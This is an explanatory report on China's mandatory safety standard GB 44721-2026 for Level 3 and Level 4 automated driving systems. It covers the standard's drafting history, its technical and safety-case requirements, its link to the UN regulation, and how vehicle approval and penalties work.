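While the main requirements for automated driving were still voluntary, cybersecurity and software updates already had mandatory standards. GB 44495-2024 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system and sets technical requirements for a vehicle's external connections, communications, software updates and data. GB 44496-2024 does the same for software updates, including those sent over the air. The 2023 guide from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology lists UN Regulations 155 and 156 as their counterparts. Both standards matter to automated driving because a cyberattack or a faulty update could make a system unsafe after it has been approved, although neither standard covers how well a vehicle drives.

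Both standards took effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment of 28 January limited them to vehicles in categories M and N and, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, applied them to vehicle types for which manufacturers newly seek approval from 1 July 2026. A manufacturer that applied in March 2026 therefore did not yet have to meet them, although they were formally in force. Some early summaries give only the January date.

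The Level 2 standard, GB 47955-2026, has a different history. Work on it began in January 2024, about a year before the mandatory project for Levels 3 and 4. According to the drafting explanation for the September 2025 draft, more than half of new-energy vehicles had Level 2 assistance. The drafters said they were acting partly because inadequate systems and misuse by drivers had led to a series of crashes that attracted wide public attention. When they consulted the 137 members of their working group in mid-2025, 64 members sent back 1,764 comments.

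The September draft would require a Level 2 system to supervise its driver closely. Above 10 km/h, the system would have to give a warning within five seconds of the driver looking away from the road. It would have to react within five seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel, or within ten if it detected that the driver was still watching the road. If the driver ignored repeated warnings, the car would stop itself and the driver would temporarily lose use of the system. Road tests would last 72 hours for each of two classes of road, one covering expressways and motorways and the other including city streets.

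MIIT opened a later version for comment from 16 to 22 April 2026, again stressing that drivers must stay engaged, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026). The ministry announced the final standard on 2 July. It covers systems that keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, as AutoTechInsight reported. From mid-2027, this mandatory standard will apply to Level 2 and the other to Levels 3 and 4.

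### From first draft to final text

MIIT assigned the Level 3 and Level 4 standard to the national automotive standards committee in 2025. On 12 February 2026 it opened a consultation on the draft and four other mandatory standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). The consultation ran for 60 days, until 13 April. IGARR's *China* (2026), dated 26 March, announced the draft as a published standard, although more than two weeks remained for comments.

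On 16 June the ministry published an approval draft, the version it intended to submit for formal approval. Xinhua reported that the comment period would run from 17 to 24 June. Eight days is little time to check a long technical document, though most of the debate had probably taken place in the spring. SAMR and SAC issued the standard on 30 July, five weeks after comments closed.

The drafters removed the "T" from the standard's number and also substantially revised its content. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists 18 main revisions in the approval draft. These are evidently changes from the 2024 standard, since the first is the change of title from "general technical requirements" to "safety requirements". The drafters added inspections of the manufacturer's safety management and of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,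 that the system is safe. They wrote specific requirements for Level 3 on motorways and urban expressways and for Level 4. They also added criteria for deciding whether two vehicles count as the same type, which an approval authority needs whenever a manufacturer changes a model.

The approval draft replaced some of the 2024 standard's vague wording with numbers. The 2024 standard required a "reasonable" cycle for checking that a Level 3 driver could take over. Under the draft, the system must confirm this by at least two indicators over a period of no more than 30 seconds, according to 杭州网's *假消息！小鹏高管回应L4级强制加激光雷达* (2026). If the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second, the system must issue a request to intervene.

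The spring draft of the mandatory standard still left plenty of room for discretion. In *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, the law firm Sidley, working from a machine translation, describes the 62-page draft as largely qualitative and full of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". Most of the few figures applied to Level 3, while the requirements for Level 4 were much shorter and more general. Sidley warns that such wording may leave considerable discretion to the officials who approve vehicles.

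### The claim that lidar would be compulsory

On 19 June, three days after MIIT published the approval draft, a video blogger claimed that it specified which sensors a car must have. According to the blogger, Level 3 cars would need both cameras and millimetre-wave radar, which would exclude camera-only systems. Level 4 cars would also need lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Yu Tao, a vice president of the carmaker XPeng, called this fake news the same evening. XPeng had an interest in the matter because its driving systems use cameras without lidar. But 九派财经's *L3必须双冗余、L4必须加激光雷达？* (2026) examined the draft and its drafting explanation and also found no such requirement. The words "lidar" and "millimetre-wave" do not appear in the draft. The blogger had also presented 1 July 2027 as a settled date when it was still only a proposal.

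Yu explained that the standard requires results, such as reliably detecting objects and coping when sensors degrade, and lets manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Yu compared it to a battery safety standard, which doesn't tell manufacturers which battery chemistry to use. According to *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (Ian, 2026), a car with any combination of sensors can qualify if it passes all the tests. Some combinations may not pass, though. A manufacturer that wants its system to drive at night has to show that the system detects what it needs to in the dark, which may be easier with lidar.

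### Stated reasons and inferred ones

In its August announcement, MIIT presents the standard as a response to the demands of a fast-growing industry, citing rapid technical progress, the spread of road testing and the two conditional Level 3 approvals of 2025. According to Ian, China had opened more than 57,000 kilometres of test roads by May 2026, up from a little over 2,000 when the ministries were revising the testing rules a few years earlier. The ministry also wants a uniform safety baseline for market access, but it does not mention any crash, misleading advertisement or robotaxi.

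The two approvals and the standard seem to have grown out of the same problem. The ministry was judging the pilot vehicles one test plan at a time, and it could not go on doing that for a whole industry. The approvals themselves almost certainly did not start the project. MIIT granted them on 15 December 2025 and had a 62-page draft ready for the public by 12 February, so the drafters must have begun work well before either car was approved.

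The need for a common baseline is therefore the best-supported reason. As a lighter option, MIIT could have cited GB/T 44721-2024 in a binding access rule, much as Shenzhen's registration rules rely on the recommended standard for automation levels. But that would have given legal force to a text with optional tests and few fixed limits. A mandatory standard required a new text. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* explains that manufacturers may not produce, sell or import products that fail to comply with a mandatory standard.

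The 2023 guide already had several driver-assistance standards moving from recommended to mandatory status, so the same change for Level 3 and Level 4 systems does not need a dramatic cause. Why automated driving joined the list between mid-2023 and 2025 still needs explaining.

Many commentators attribute the change to driver-assistance crashes and misleading marketing. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes the earlier regime as one of "corporate self-discipline and lenient oversight", in which some carmakers marketed Level 2 cars in ambiguous terms and sent out software updates without enough validation. Crashes are an official reason for the Level 2 standard, given by its drafters, but only an inferred reason for the Level 3 and 4 standard. The cars in question had Level 2 systems, which GB 44721-2026 does not cover, and hardly any Level 3 cars were on the road. Public anger about driver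 assistance may well have made MIIT more cautious about Level 3, and a compulsory test should make it harder to pass off a lesser system as Level 3. But the ministry has not given either as its reason.

The UN's work had a clearer influence, mainly on the content. China led the drafting of a UN global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which was approved in June 2026, and MIIT says it kept the core requirements of its own standard in line with that regulation. Sidley found that the February draft already relied heavily on the UN text, which was still pending. Being able to borrow from that text helps explain why the Chinese drafters finished so quickly. It explains the standard's mandatory status less well, because in 2023 the planners had also listed the data recorder for automated driving as mandatory without naming any UN counterpart.

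The evidence is thinnest for robotaxi incidents as a cause. Ian writes that high-profile incidents in China and abroad helped prompt the change, and *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* links the February draft to crashes, some of them fatal, involving vehicles with automated functions, including robotaxis. Neither account names a case or quotes an official making the connection. The connection is still possible without official confirmation, especially as Sidley mentions allegations that Chinese authorities have censored reports of deadly crashes. An incident in 2026 may have led the drafters to tighten the text, but it cannot have started a project that was already under way in 2025.

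## What does the standard require of a vehicle and its manufacturer?

GB 44721-2026 sets a general safety level for automated driving systems, specific rules on how they drive and interact with their users, and duties for the companies that build them. Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard “Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems”* (2026) contains a translation of MIIT's explanation of the final text. Sun Hang, the drafter whom 唐 interviewed, gave some of the standard's figures. Other details come from reports on the February and June drafts and may have changed before the final version.

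### As safe as a competent and attentive driver

According to MIIT, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver performing the same task. It must also pose no unreasonable risk to its users or to other people on the road.

The first requirement is stricter than matching the average driver. Crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system could crash less often than average and still be less safe than an attentive driver. The second covers dangers that a comparison of overall records might hide. For example, a system that rarely hits anything might occasionally brake hard on a clear expressway because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Its record might look as good as a careful driver's, but it would expose the people behind it to a risk that a careful driver would not create.

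The standard sets the minimum for sale. The government's September 2026 industry plan, which runs to 2030, is more ambitious. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the plan aims for systems that are substantially safer than human drivers.

MIIT mentions no maximum crash rate in its explanation, and Sidley found the February draft largely qualitative. A crash-rate limit would be hard to check before a car goes on sale. Suppose, for illustration, that competent and attentive drivers cause one serious crash every 10 million kilometres. To be 95% confident that a system was no worse, testers would need it to drive about 30 million kilometres without a serious crash, because a system exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far by luck. A major software update could also make much of that testing irrelevant.

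Comparing the system with a driver in one situation at a time is more practical. For example, a car may be travelling at 80 km/h when another cuts in ahead at 50 km/h. If an attentive driver reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres during the reaction and by another 5 metres before the speeds match. The driver would avoid a collision if the gap were more than about 13 metres, so the system should too. If the gap were only eight metres, the driver would also hit the other car, so a crash would not by itself show that the system was worse.

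The result depends heavily on these figures, which are not from the standard. If the imagined driver reacts in half a second, nine metres of room is enough. A manufacturer and an inspector could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test if they disagree about what a competent driver can do.

### Switching on and driving

The system must switch on and off safely, and the standard specifies how it signals that it is ready, active or switching off. When the system is ready but not yet active, the person is still driving. As in the access pilot, the June draft required an active system to do all the driving and check its design operating conditions, according to National Business Daily's *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”* (2026).

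MIIT gives no general speed limit for Level 3 systems in its explanation. Manufacturers choose the operating conditions, so the same standard can apply to a system for traffic jams and to one for fast motorway traffic.

The standard sets safety requirements for a range of driving situations and defines a uniform set of test scenarios. Sun mentioned electric bicycles as one of the scenarios that tailor the standard to Chinese roads. Electric bicycles are common in China, faster than ordinary bicycles, and often share space with cars.

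A Level 4 vehicle may have no driver, so it must handle some tasks that a driver otherwise would. The February draft required Level 4 vehicles to give way to police, fire and other emergency vehicles and to be able to communicate with law enforcement, according to the trade site EVMagz.

### When a Level 3 driver has to take over

A Level 3 system must check whether the driver is able to take over. According to Sun's interview with 唐, the final standard has the same 30-second limit as the June draft for judging the driver's condition, and it requires checks that the driver is seated and wearing a seat belt.

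At 80 km/h, a car travels about 670 metres in 30 seconds. The Level 2 draft has a much shorter limit of five seconds, but that limit is for looking away, which a Level 2 driver is not supposed to do. A Level 3 driver may look away but has to remain fit to drive, and it takes longer to tell sleep from a long blink or a glance at a book.

Under the June draft, the manufacturer had to specify in the safety case when the system would skip the takeover request and go straight to a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to Sun, the manoeuvre at Level 3 aims to move the vehicle to the side of the road, clear of traffic, and stop. At Level 4 it aims to reach a safe area clear of traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement. In a long tunnel with a narrow verge, for example, a Level 4 vehicle might have to drive out before stopping, if it still could.

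According to EVMagz, the vehicle in the February draft could change lanes on its way to a safe stop. It would switch on its hazard lights and warn the user with sounds, visual signals or vibration until it reached a safe state.

Stopping at the roadside may require more of Level 3 cars than the access pilot did, because both models approved in the pilot must keep to a single lane. Unless their approvals make an exception for emergencies, a car in the middle lane would have to stop in that lane. Under the standard, a manufacturer would probably need to show that its system can change lanes safely when nobody takes over, or explain why it cannot always do so.

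In the 2024 text, the system normally had to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond to a takeover request. That protects a driver who is slow to respond, but it does not settle who is liable for a crash. Ji Xuehong, who directs an automotive research centre at North China University of Technology, said in Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that under the standard the driver is responsible if ten seconds pass after a request without a takeover. This reading needs caution because MIIT mentions no such rule in its explanation.

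### Remote assistance at Level 4

Robotaxi companies have staff who help vehicles from a control centre. The final standard covers this remote assistance, as TechNode noted. Under the June draft, a Level 4 system could receive help but could not depend on it to perform the dynamic driving task, and had to keep performing the whole task while receiving help.

Suppose a robotaxi stops at roadworks where the only way through is across a solid line. A person in the control centre might look at the camera images and confirm that it may cross. The vehicle would still have to steer, choose its speed and watch for oncoming traffic. If the connection failed halfway through, it would have to finish the manoeuvre or stop safely by itself.

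Under the June draft's wording, a manufacturer could not rely on a remote driver, who steers and brakes the vehicle, to do what its Level 4 system cannot. This would apply even in a city such as Chongqing that allows remote takeovers.

### Informing and training users

Manufacturers must tell users the level of automation, what the system can and cannot do, how it controls the vehicle and when the user's role changes. The February draft went further by requiring the manufacturer to show that a user had received suitable training or instruction before first switching on a Level 3 system. MIIT lists training on how to operate the system among the areas where the final standard improves on the UN regulation.

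A dealer can train the first buyer when handing over the car, but a relative who borrows it or someone who buys it second-hand is harder to reach. The car could show drivers a lesson on its screen before the system will switch on, although neither MIIT nor EVMagz describes how manufacturers should meet the requirement.

Even writers on the subject can misunderstand the user's role. The trade site CCTIME, in *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (2026), advises drivers of Level 3 cars that meet the standard not to relax their observation of the road completely, which is close to the duty of a Level 2 driver. An owner who makes the opposite mistake and treats a Level 2 car as Level 3 is in much greater danger.

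### Recorders, lights and parking

The February draft required vehicles to have a data recorder for automated driving. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, sets out how the recorder must store data on the driving system's operation and on events such as crashes.

The lighting standard covers whether people outside the car should be able to see that the system is driving. MIIT released a draft revision of that standard for comment on 20 October 2026. It proposes blue-green lamps for vehicles at Level 3 and above, with requirements linked to when the system is active.

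The same consultation includes two mandatory standards on parking, one for combined driver assistance during parking and one for automated parking systems, which GB 44721-2026 excludes. MIIT has not explained the exclusion in its account of the standard, but tests for motorway driving would reveal little about how well a vehicle parks, because parking involves moving slowly among pillars, pedestrians and parked cars, often on private land.

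Both parking standards are still drafts. If MIIT keeps to its proposed date, the mandatory standard for automated parking will take effect six months after the one for Level 3 and Level 4 driving.

### How the manufacturer must manage safety

The manufacturer's duties cover design, production and the time after the vehicle is on the road. MIIT groups them under safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement, but does not define these headings in its explanation.

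Suppose reports from customers' cars suggest that a Level 3 system brakes late for electric bicycles crossing at dusk. Under its safety policy, the company should already have decided who is responsible for safety and who can order the function switched off, even if the sales department objects. Risk management means finding out why the system brakes late, how often it happens and how serious a crash could be, then choosing a remedy, such as lowering the system's top speed at dusk while the company works on better detection.

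Safety assurance means checking that the remedy works, first with new tests and later with data from the cars. For safety improvement, the company might add crossings at dusk to the tests that every later version must pass, and tell teams working on other models about the problem.

The management system must also cover over-the-air updates, the response to crashes after sale, and supply-chain risks, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026). The supply-chain requirement is important for carmakers that buy their driving software from another company, because the standard requires them to manage the safety of a system they may not have written.

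Gu Gongyao, a vice president of the driving-software company Momenta, counts seven headings instead of four. The other three are the management of design and development, production, and safety after deployment. The two counts are compatible because, in MIIT's description, a company must cover the four main headings at each of these stages.

During development, the manufacturer must also run simulations, track tests and road tests, and have the facilities to do them properly. These tests are in addition to the later third-party tests.

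### Building a safety case

The manufacturer must also compile a safety case for the system. In the June draft, this consisted of claims that the system is safe in particular respects, arguments for those claims, and evidence supporting the arguments. National Business Daily contrasts this with carmakers' habit of citing the distance their test cars have driven, the number of cities covered or the size of their AI models. Under the new approach, a million kilometres of driving would be weak evidence unless the manufacturer explained what the cars encountered and which claim the results supported.

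The consultation draft had a 17-page annex on the safety case. The longer Chinese report by Ge and Xiao, *自动驾驶首部强标落地* (2026), lists its main contents:

- a description of the system's functions, including the conditions for switching it on and off
- an outline of its hardware and software and their connections with the rest of the vehicle
- the risks the manufacturer has identified, and how it has reduced, mitigated or accepted each one
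- a summary of the hazard analysis and risk assessment
- the criteria and targets for checking the system

The manufacturer can therefore accept some risks, as long as it explains why they are reasonable.

In the invented example below, a Level 3 car drives on an expressway at up to 80 km/h. The claim is that if the driver does not respond to a takeover request near the end of the permitted section, the car will stop at the roadside without unreasonable risk to anyone.

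| Step | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks in time | It knows from its map where the section ends and issues a request 600 metres before | Records of test drives past every exit on the route |
| It keeps driving while it waits | Its sensors and computer go on performing the whole driving task for ten seconds | Track tests in which the driver stays passive while another car cuts in or brakes |
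| It reaches the roadside | It finds a gap, changes lanes once and brakes gently | Thousands of simulated runs in different traffic, with some repeated on the track |
| It can cope with a fault | It has a second power supply and a second way to brake | Tests in which engineers disable parts during the manoeuvre |

The manufacturer would have to justify the 600 metres. At 80 km/h, the car covers 222 metres in the ten seconds it waits for the driver. A five-second lane change takes another 111 metres, and braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 123. The total is 456 metres, which leaves 144 metres in case the system has to wait for a gap in traffic.

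At 22 metres per second, that margin lasts about six and a half seconds. In dense traffic, a gap might take longer to appear, and an inspector could reasonably ask what happens then. The manufacturer might have the car issue the request earlier or slow down while it waits, or it might exclude heavy traffic from the design operating conditions. It could also argue that stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is an acceptable last resort, but it would need evidence that drivers behind could avoid the stationary car.

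Under the June draft, the manufacturer also had to verify that its simulation tools gave results consistent with those from real vehicles. If simulated cars always left a gap for the lane change but drivers on the real expressway did not, thousands of successful runs would be little evidence that the system could change lanes safely there. Together, the different kinds of test had to cover enough scenarios, in enough depth, to support the safety claims.

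### What changed from the 2024 standard

The new standard keeps much of the subject matter of GB/T 44721-2024 but makes several requirements firmer and has inspectors check more of them. The table draws on IGARR's comparison of the structure of the February draft and the 2024 text, and on MIIT's and Sun's explanations of the final version.

| Subject | 2024 standard | 2026 standard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
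| Vehicle categories | M and N | M and N | Unchanged |
| Levels | 3 and above | 3 and 4 | Narrowed |
| Indicators of a Level 3 driver's condition | At least two | At least two | Unchanged |
| Time for each check | A "reasonable" cycle | No more than 30 seconds | Tightened |
| Kinds of test during development | A suitable choice of simulation, track and road | All three | Tightened |
| Level 3 on motorways and urban expressways | No separate annex | Separate annex | Added |
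| Level 4 | No separate annex | Separate annex, including remote assistance | Added |
| Manufacturer's safety management | Part of an annex | A chapter of the main text, with inspection | Tightened |
| Safety case | Material in five parts of an annex | An annex of its own, with inspection | Reorganised and tightened |

Ge and Xiao call the safety case the most important innovation in the new standard. The main change is that a manufacturer must now submit it for inspection and can lose the right to sell the car if the argument is weak. IGARR's comparison suggests that the content is less new, since the annex grew out of material in the 2024 text.

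Ji's comment suggests that the 2024 standard's ten-second minimum for a takeover is still in the text, but MIIT does not mention it.

### The UN regulation and China's part in it

China jointly led the work on the UN regulation, GTR No. 26, with the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit*. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the text in Geneva after a vote by the contracting parties.

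The Chinese standard takes much the same approach as the UN regulation, which sets technical requirements for the automated driving system and obliges manufacturers to manage safety, document the product's safety, test it thoroughly and monitor it after deployment.

The Chinese standard adds to the UN text's core requirements with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, more provisions for informing and training users, and uniform test scenarios. The uniform scenarios probably make the most practical difference, because they let a testing body put different manufacturers' cars through comparable tests. In the access pilot, each company proposed its own plan. Uniform scenarios may also encourage companies to tune their systems to the tests, which is one reason to have a safety case and road tests as well.

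*ADS rules in place with key Chinese input* (Li, 2026) describes the UN regulation as replacing fragmented national rules with a unified framework. The Chinese standard followed only weeks later and adds requirements of its own, so the rules are not fully unified. A European carmaker that has prepared its documents for the UN regulation can probably reuse much of the work in China, but it must also meet the additional requirements. SESEC advises European companies to identify the differences and estimate the cost of complying.

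Sun sees the standard as a basis for Chinese carmakers to sell abroad and for countries to recognise one another's technical work. Similar requirements should make that easier, although other countries would still have to agree to accept Chinese test results.

The UN text is also likely to change. In September 2026, a UN working party adopted a non-binding guide to interpreting it. A revised version of the guide, prepared for November, explains that a system may combine what its sensors detect with other information, such as map data, when it performs the driving task in "real time". China, the United States, the European Union and four other countries have also proposed at least two rounds of amendments to the UN text, with the final drafts due by January 2029. If those amendments go ahead, MIIT will have to revise its standard or let it diverge from the UN text.

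### Costs, vague terms and gaps in testing

Industry figures quoted in the Chinese press have mostly welcomed the standard. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Xiao and Ge that it would help stop carmakers from treating consumers as test subjects. Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer in China for the parts supplier Valeo, expects the rules on monitoring drivers and informing users to reduce misuse. The robotaxi company Pony.ai told Economic Information Daily that Level 4 was entering a new phase of large-scale market access.

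Some of these supporters also stand to gain from stricter rules. Gu Gongyao said that Momenta had been closely involved in discussing the standard, and that the standard would give leading suppliers with full testing capabilities a stronger competitive advantage. This interest makes a supplier's praise weak evidence that the requirements are sufficient, though it does not make the requirements wrong.

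Complying with the standard will probably cost small manufacturers more per car than large ones. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, told National Business Daily that carmakers would spend more on backup systems, more powerful chips and safety documentation, and that insurance costs would rise. Jiang expects the costs to fall as production grows, much as BYD has used bulk purchasing to make driver assistance cheaper. That will help large manufacturers more than small ones, because much of the work on a safety case is the same whether a company sells 5,000 cars or 500,000.

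Cui likewise expects smaller companies that depend on systems they buy to face more pressure than large ones that develop and test their own, but does not expect widespread price rises in the short term. None of these forecasts includes the cost per model, so it is hard to say how many companies the standard might keep out of the market.

Opinions differ more sharply on how clear the requirements are. Ji told Ge and Xiao that the move to Level 3 makes a system's limits much clearer than the industry's labels for driver assistance do, because a manufacturer must specify the roads and weather in which its system can drive. Sidley, however, warned about the vague wording of the February draft. Both can be right, because a manufacturer may know exactly where its system is meant to work without knowing how well it must drive there.

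Replacing every vague word with a number would also cause problems. A distance that is safe in a traffic jam may be too short on a motorway, and a detailed rule written for today's systems could exclude a better design. General wording is easier to defend if inspectors apply it consistently and explain their decisions. Otherwise, two manufacturers with similar evidence could get different decisions.

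The tests have gaps, even with the new electric-bicycle scenario. CCTIME points out that the standard sets a minimum and cannot remove all risk, and that the reliability of driving software in extreme situations is still an unsolved problem. The current track tests also leave out some ordinary conditions, such as wet roads. If a manufacturer includes heavy rain in its system's design operating conditions, passing those tests will not show that the car can stop in time on a wet road. The manufacturer would need evidence from simulation, road tests in the rain or its own extra tests.

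## What does mandatory status change in the approval of a vehicle?

Carmakers can legally ignore the recommended standard of 2024, but they will have to meet the mandatory one. Article 25 of the Standardization Law forbids anyone to produce, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. From 1 July 2027, a new Level 3 or Level 4 model that does not meet GB 44721-2026 therefore cannot lawfully go on sale in China.

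### Where the penalties are

GB 44721-2026 consists of technical requirements, and other texts set the penalties for ignoring them. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, argue that the word "mandatory" leads people to mistake such standards for law. In their view, a standard has no binding force of its own, and only the laws behind it can compel a manufacturer to comply.

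The Standardization Law itself sets out only some of the consequences of a violation. Article 37 refers violations to other statutes, including the Product Quality Law and the laws on import inspection and consumer rights. It also requires the authorities to enter the violation in the company's credit record, and allows prosecution where the conduct amounts to a crime. Article 36 adds civil liability.

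Article 49 of the Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, sets the penalties. A company that makes or sells products below the national standards for health and safety must stop doing so, forfeit the products and any illegal income, and pay a fine of one to three times the value of the goods, including those already sold. For 1,000 cars priced at 200,000 yuan each, the fine alone would be between 200 million and 600 million yuan. In serious cases the company loses its business licence.

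Article 103 of the Road Traffic Safety Law now in force covers carmakers. If a company has approval for a model but lets substandard cars leave the factory because it ignored national safety standards, the Product Quality Law applies. Selling a model that never had market access carries heavier penalties. The authorities confiscate the cars and parts, may add a fine of three to five times their value, and revoke the business licence.

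Under Article 103, officials can also be demoted or dismissed if they approve a substandard vehicle model because they did not review it strictly against the national safety standards. Officials deciding on the first Level 3 cars under a partly qualitative standard therefore have a personal reason to ask for more evidence than it requires.

Few large carmakers are likely to risk these fines, because MIIT can refuse market access. The trade site CCTIME expects MIIT to refuse Level 3 and Level 4 products that do not meet the standard. A refused company has broken no law and can correct the fault and apply again. It can also remove the Level 3 function and seek approval for the same car with Level 2 driver assistance, which has to meet its own mandatory standard.

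### Three checks instead of one test

MIIT's method for checking compliance consists of a check of the company's ability to assure safety, an inspection of the safety case, and confirmation tests on the product, according to Zhitong Finance's translation of the ministry's explanation.

The first check is mainly of the manufacturer, not the vehicle. Reviewers need to find out whether the manufacturer has the people and procedures to discover a hazard and the authority to act on it. A carmaker that buys an excellent driving system could fail this check if nobody on its staff can tell whether the supplier's next version is worse.

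MIIT does not name the reviewers in its explanation. Under its general access rules, a technical body that it commissions already organises the expert review of applications, so that body is the obvious candidate to carry out this check and inspect the safety case. The review of the company will probably happen more than once, since Xiao and Ge report that regulators can repeat it periodically. A manufacturer that passes in 2027 and then dismisses half its safety team may therefore have to justify the cuts at a later review.

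MIIT wants inspectors to judge whether the safety case is complete and robust. If a manufacturer claims the car can drive at night but submits only daytime test results, the safety case is incomplete. If it submits results from 500 night drives, all on well-lit expressways, the claim has some evidence behind it, but the case is not robust because that evidence is not enough to support driving on unlit stretches.

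Independent testing bodies then check whether the car performs as described in the file. They run the confirmation tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, using the three recommended standards for those methods. In the access pilot, the manufacturer ran the tests itself.

Passing these tests does not prove that a system is good, though they can catch a bad one. A system that fails a given scenario one time in ten would pass all three attempts in the current track tests about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). One that fails one time in a hundred would pass 97% of the time, although that failure rate would be far too high for something as common as another car cutting in. Rare failures have to be found in the manufacturer's much larger body of evidence, which is why the ministry did not rely on a driving test alone.

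MIIT has not suggested that a strong result in one check can make up for a weak one in another. Good performance on the track would not fix a safety case that omits a hazard, because the track scenarios might omit it too. MIIT's explanation also leaves out details an applicant would want, such as how testing bodies will choose from the uniform scenarios and how a company can challenge a result it thinks is wrong.

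Newer end-to-end systems are harder to inspect because a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, so an engineer cannot always trace a mistake to a separate component for recognising objects or planning a path. The committee behind the standard published six draft guiding documents on AI in vehicles on 10 November 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. One covers developing end-to-end models and another covers testing driving systems that use them. Comments are open until 10 December. The final documents would still be guidance, so an inspector could not refuse a car merely for departing from them.

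### Which vehicles, and from when

Ian reported that the June draft would require new vehicle types to comply from the day the standard took effect, and already approved types from the thirteenth month of implementation. Implementation starts in July 2027, so the thirteenth month is July 2028.

MIIT's announcement of the final standard gives only one date, 1 July 2027. The later date for approved types, July 2028, comes from the draft. It is probably unchanged, because the standards authorities issued the final text only five weeks after comments closed, but a manufacturer should treat it as a planning assumption until it has checked the implementation clause of the final standard.

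Applying the draft's dates to the vehicles now on Chinese roads gives the following picture.

| Vehicle | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A new Level 3 or Level 4 type that seeks approval after 1 July 2027 | Has to meet the standard before it goes on sale |
| A type that gained access before that date | Has until July 2028, after which newly built cars have to comply |
| The Deepal SL03 and Arcfox Alpha S, approved conditionally in 2025 | The same, if conditional access counts as approval and has not expired |
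| A Level 3 car that an operator already owns | Can stay in use as far as the standard is concerned |
| A robotaxi on a temporary test plate | Unaffected until its maker seeks market access for it as a Level 4 vehicle |

The fourth row follows from the wording of the Standardization Law, which bans the production, sale and import of noncompliant products. A car that left the factory in 2026 has already passed those stages. Its owner could still lose the automated function for other reasons, such as a recall or the end of the pilot approval.

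Many robotaxis drive under the testing and demonstration rules, and their Level 4 systems have no market access for the standard to govern. The standard will therefore apply to these fleets only when their makers want to sell such vehicles in quantity, or where a city requires market access before operators can charge fares. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 already include vehicle access among the prerequisites for commercial services. EVMagz's description of the change as one from voluntary to mandatory rules for both carmakers and robotaxi operators leaves out these conditions.

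It is unclear whether a model must meet the standard if its application is pending on 1 July 2027. Ian's summary applies this first date to "newly type-approved models", which could mean models that MIIT approves after the date or models whose makers apply after it. Under the second reading, a company that files in May and expects a decision in August could gain an extra year. The 2026 amendment to the cybersecurity and software-update standards used the date of application, and doing the same would make sense here.

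### When a changed car becomes a new type

The extra year for approved types is useful only if the type stays the same. The June draft introduced criteria for deciding whether it has. According to National Business Daily, they cover the driving software, the sensing system, the automated functions, the design operating conditions and the strategy for minimal risk manoeuvres.

Carmakers often change cars after approval. A manufacturer with an approved Level 3 car might replace a camera in September 2027, or extend the system's use from dry roads to light rain. If the change takes the car outside its approved type, the company may have to meet the new standard at once instead of in July 2028. How much this burdens carmakers will depend on which changes count as a new type. Almost every update changes some software, so treating each one as a new type would overwhelm the inspectors.

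The criteria also help manufacturers. If a company sells two versions of a car that have the same driving system and differ only in paint and upholstery, it should not have to prove twice that the system can stop the car at the roadside.

### One car, two approvals

An imaginary electric saloon has a Level 3 system for expressways, designed for speeds of up to 80 km/h. In the first case, its maker seeks approval in 2025 through the pilot. In the second, the maker first submits the same car to MIIT in November 2027.

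| Step | 2025, in the pilot | Late 2027, under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Getting started | The maker needs an operator, a willing city and selection by four ministries | The maker applies to MIIT for the type, unless MIIT keeps the pilot as the entry route |
| 2. What counts as safe | The maker proposes its own criteria and test plan, and MIIT and MPS confirm them | The standard sets the level of safety and the test scenarios |
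| 3. The company | It shows that it has the staff and procedures in the pilot guide | It passes a review of its safety management |
| 4. The argument | It explains its safety measures and results under its own plan | It submits a safety case for inspection |
| 5. The tests | It runs them under official supervision | It runs its own during development, then a third party runs confirmation tests |
| 6. Other standards | It tests cybersecurity, updates and data recording under the guide | It also meets the mandatory standards on these subjects and on general vehicle safety |
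| 7. The decision | MIIT uses its power to exempt new technology, and limits the area of use | MIIT can apply ordinary access conditions, but has not promised access without limits |

Some of the work done for the pilot carries over to approval in 2027. The pilot's implementation guide required a dedicated development organisation and a database recording who made the sensing, decision and control systems and how they performed. A company that had built both would already have much of what the reviewers want at step 3.

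The two routes differ most at step 2. In 2025 the maker might have proposed that its car should brake for a vehicle cutting in 15 metres ahead, and an official would have had to decide whether 15 metres was demanding enough. Another company might have proposed 20 metres. With uniform scenarios, the maker can find out before applying whether its system can handle them.

Step 4 probably adds the most work. The maker may have thousands of hours of recordings from 2025, but it now has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim. If it has changed the software since then, it also has to show that the old results still apply. No longer having to find a city and an operator may save months, and some companies will use that time to work on the safety case.

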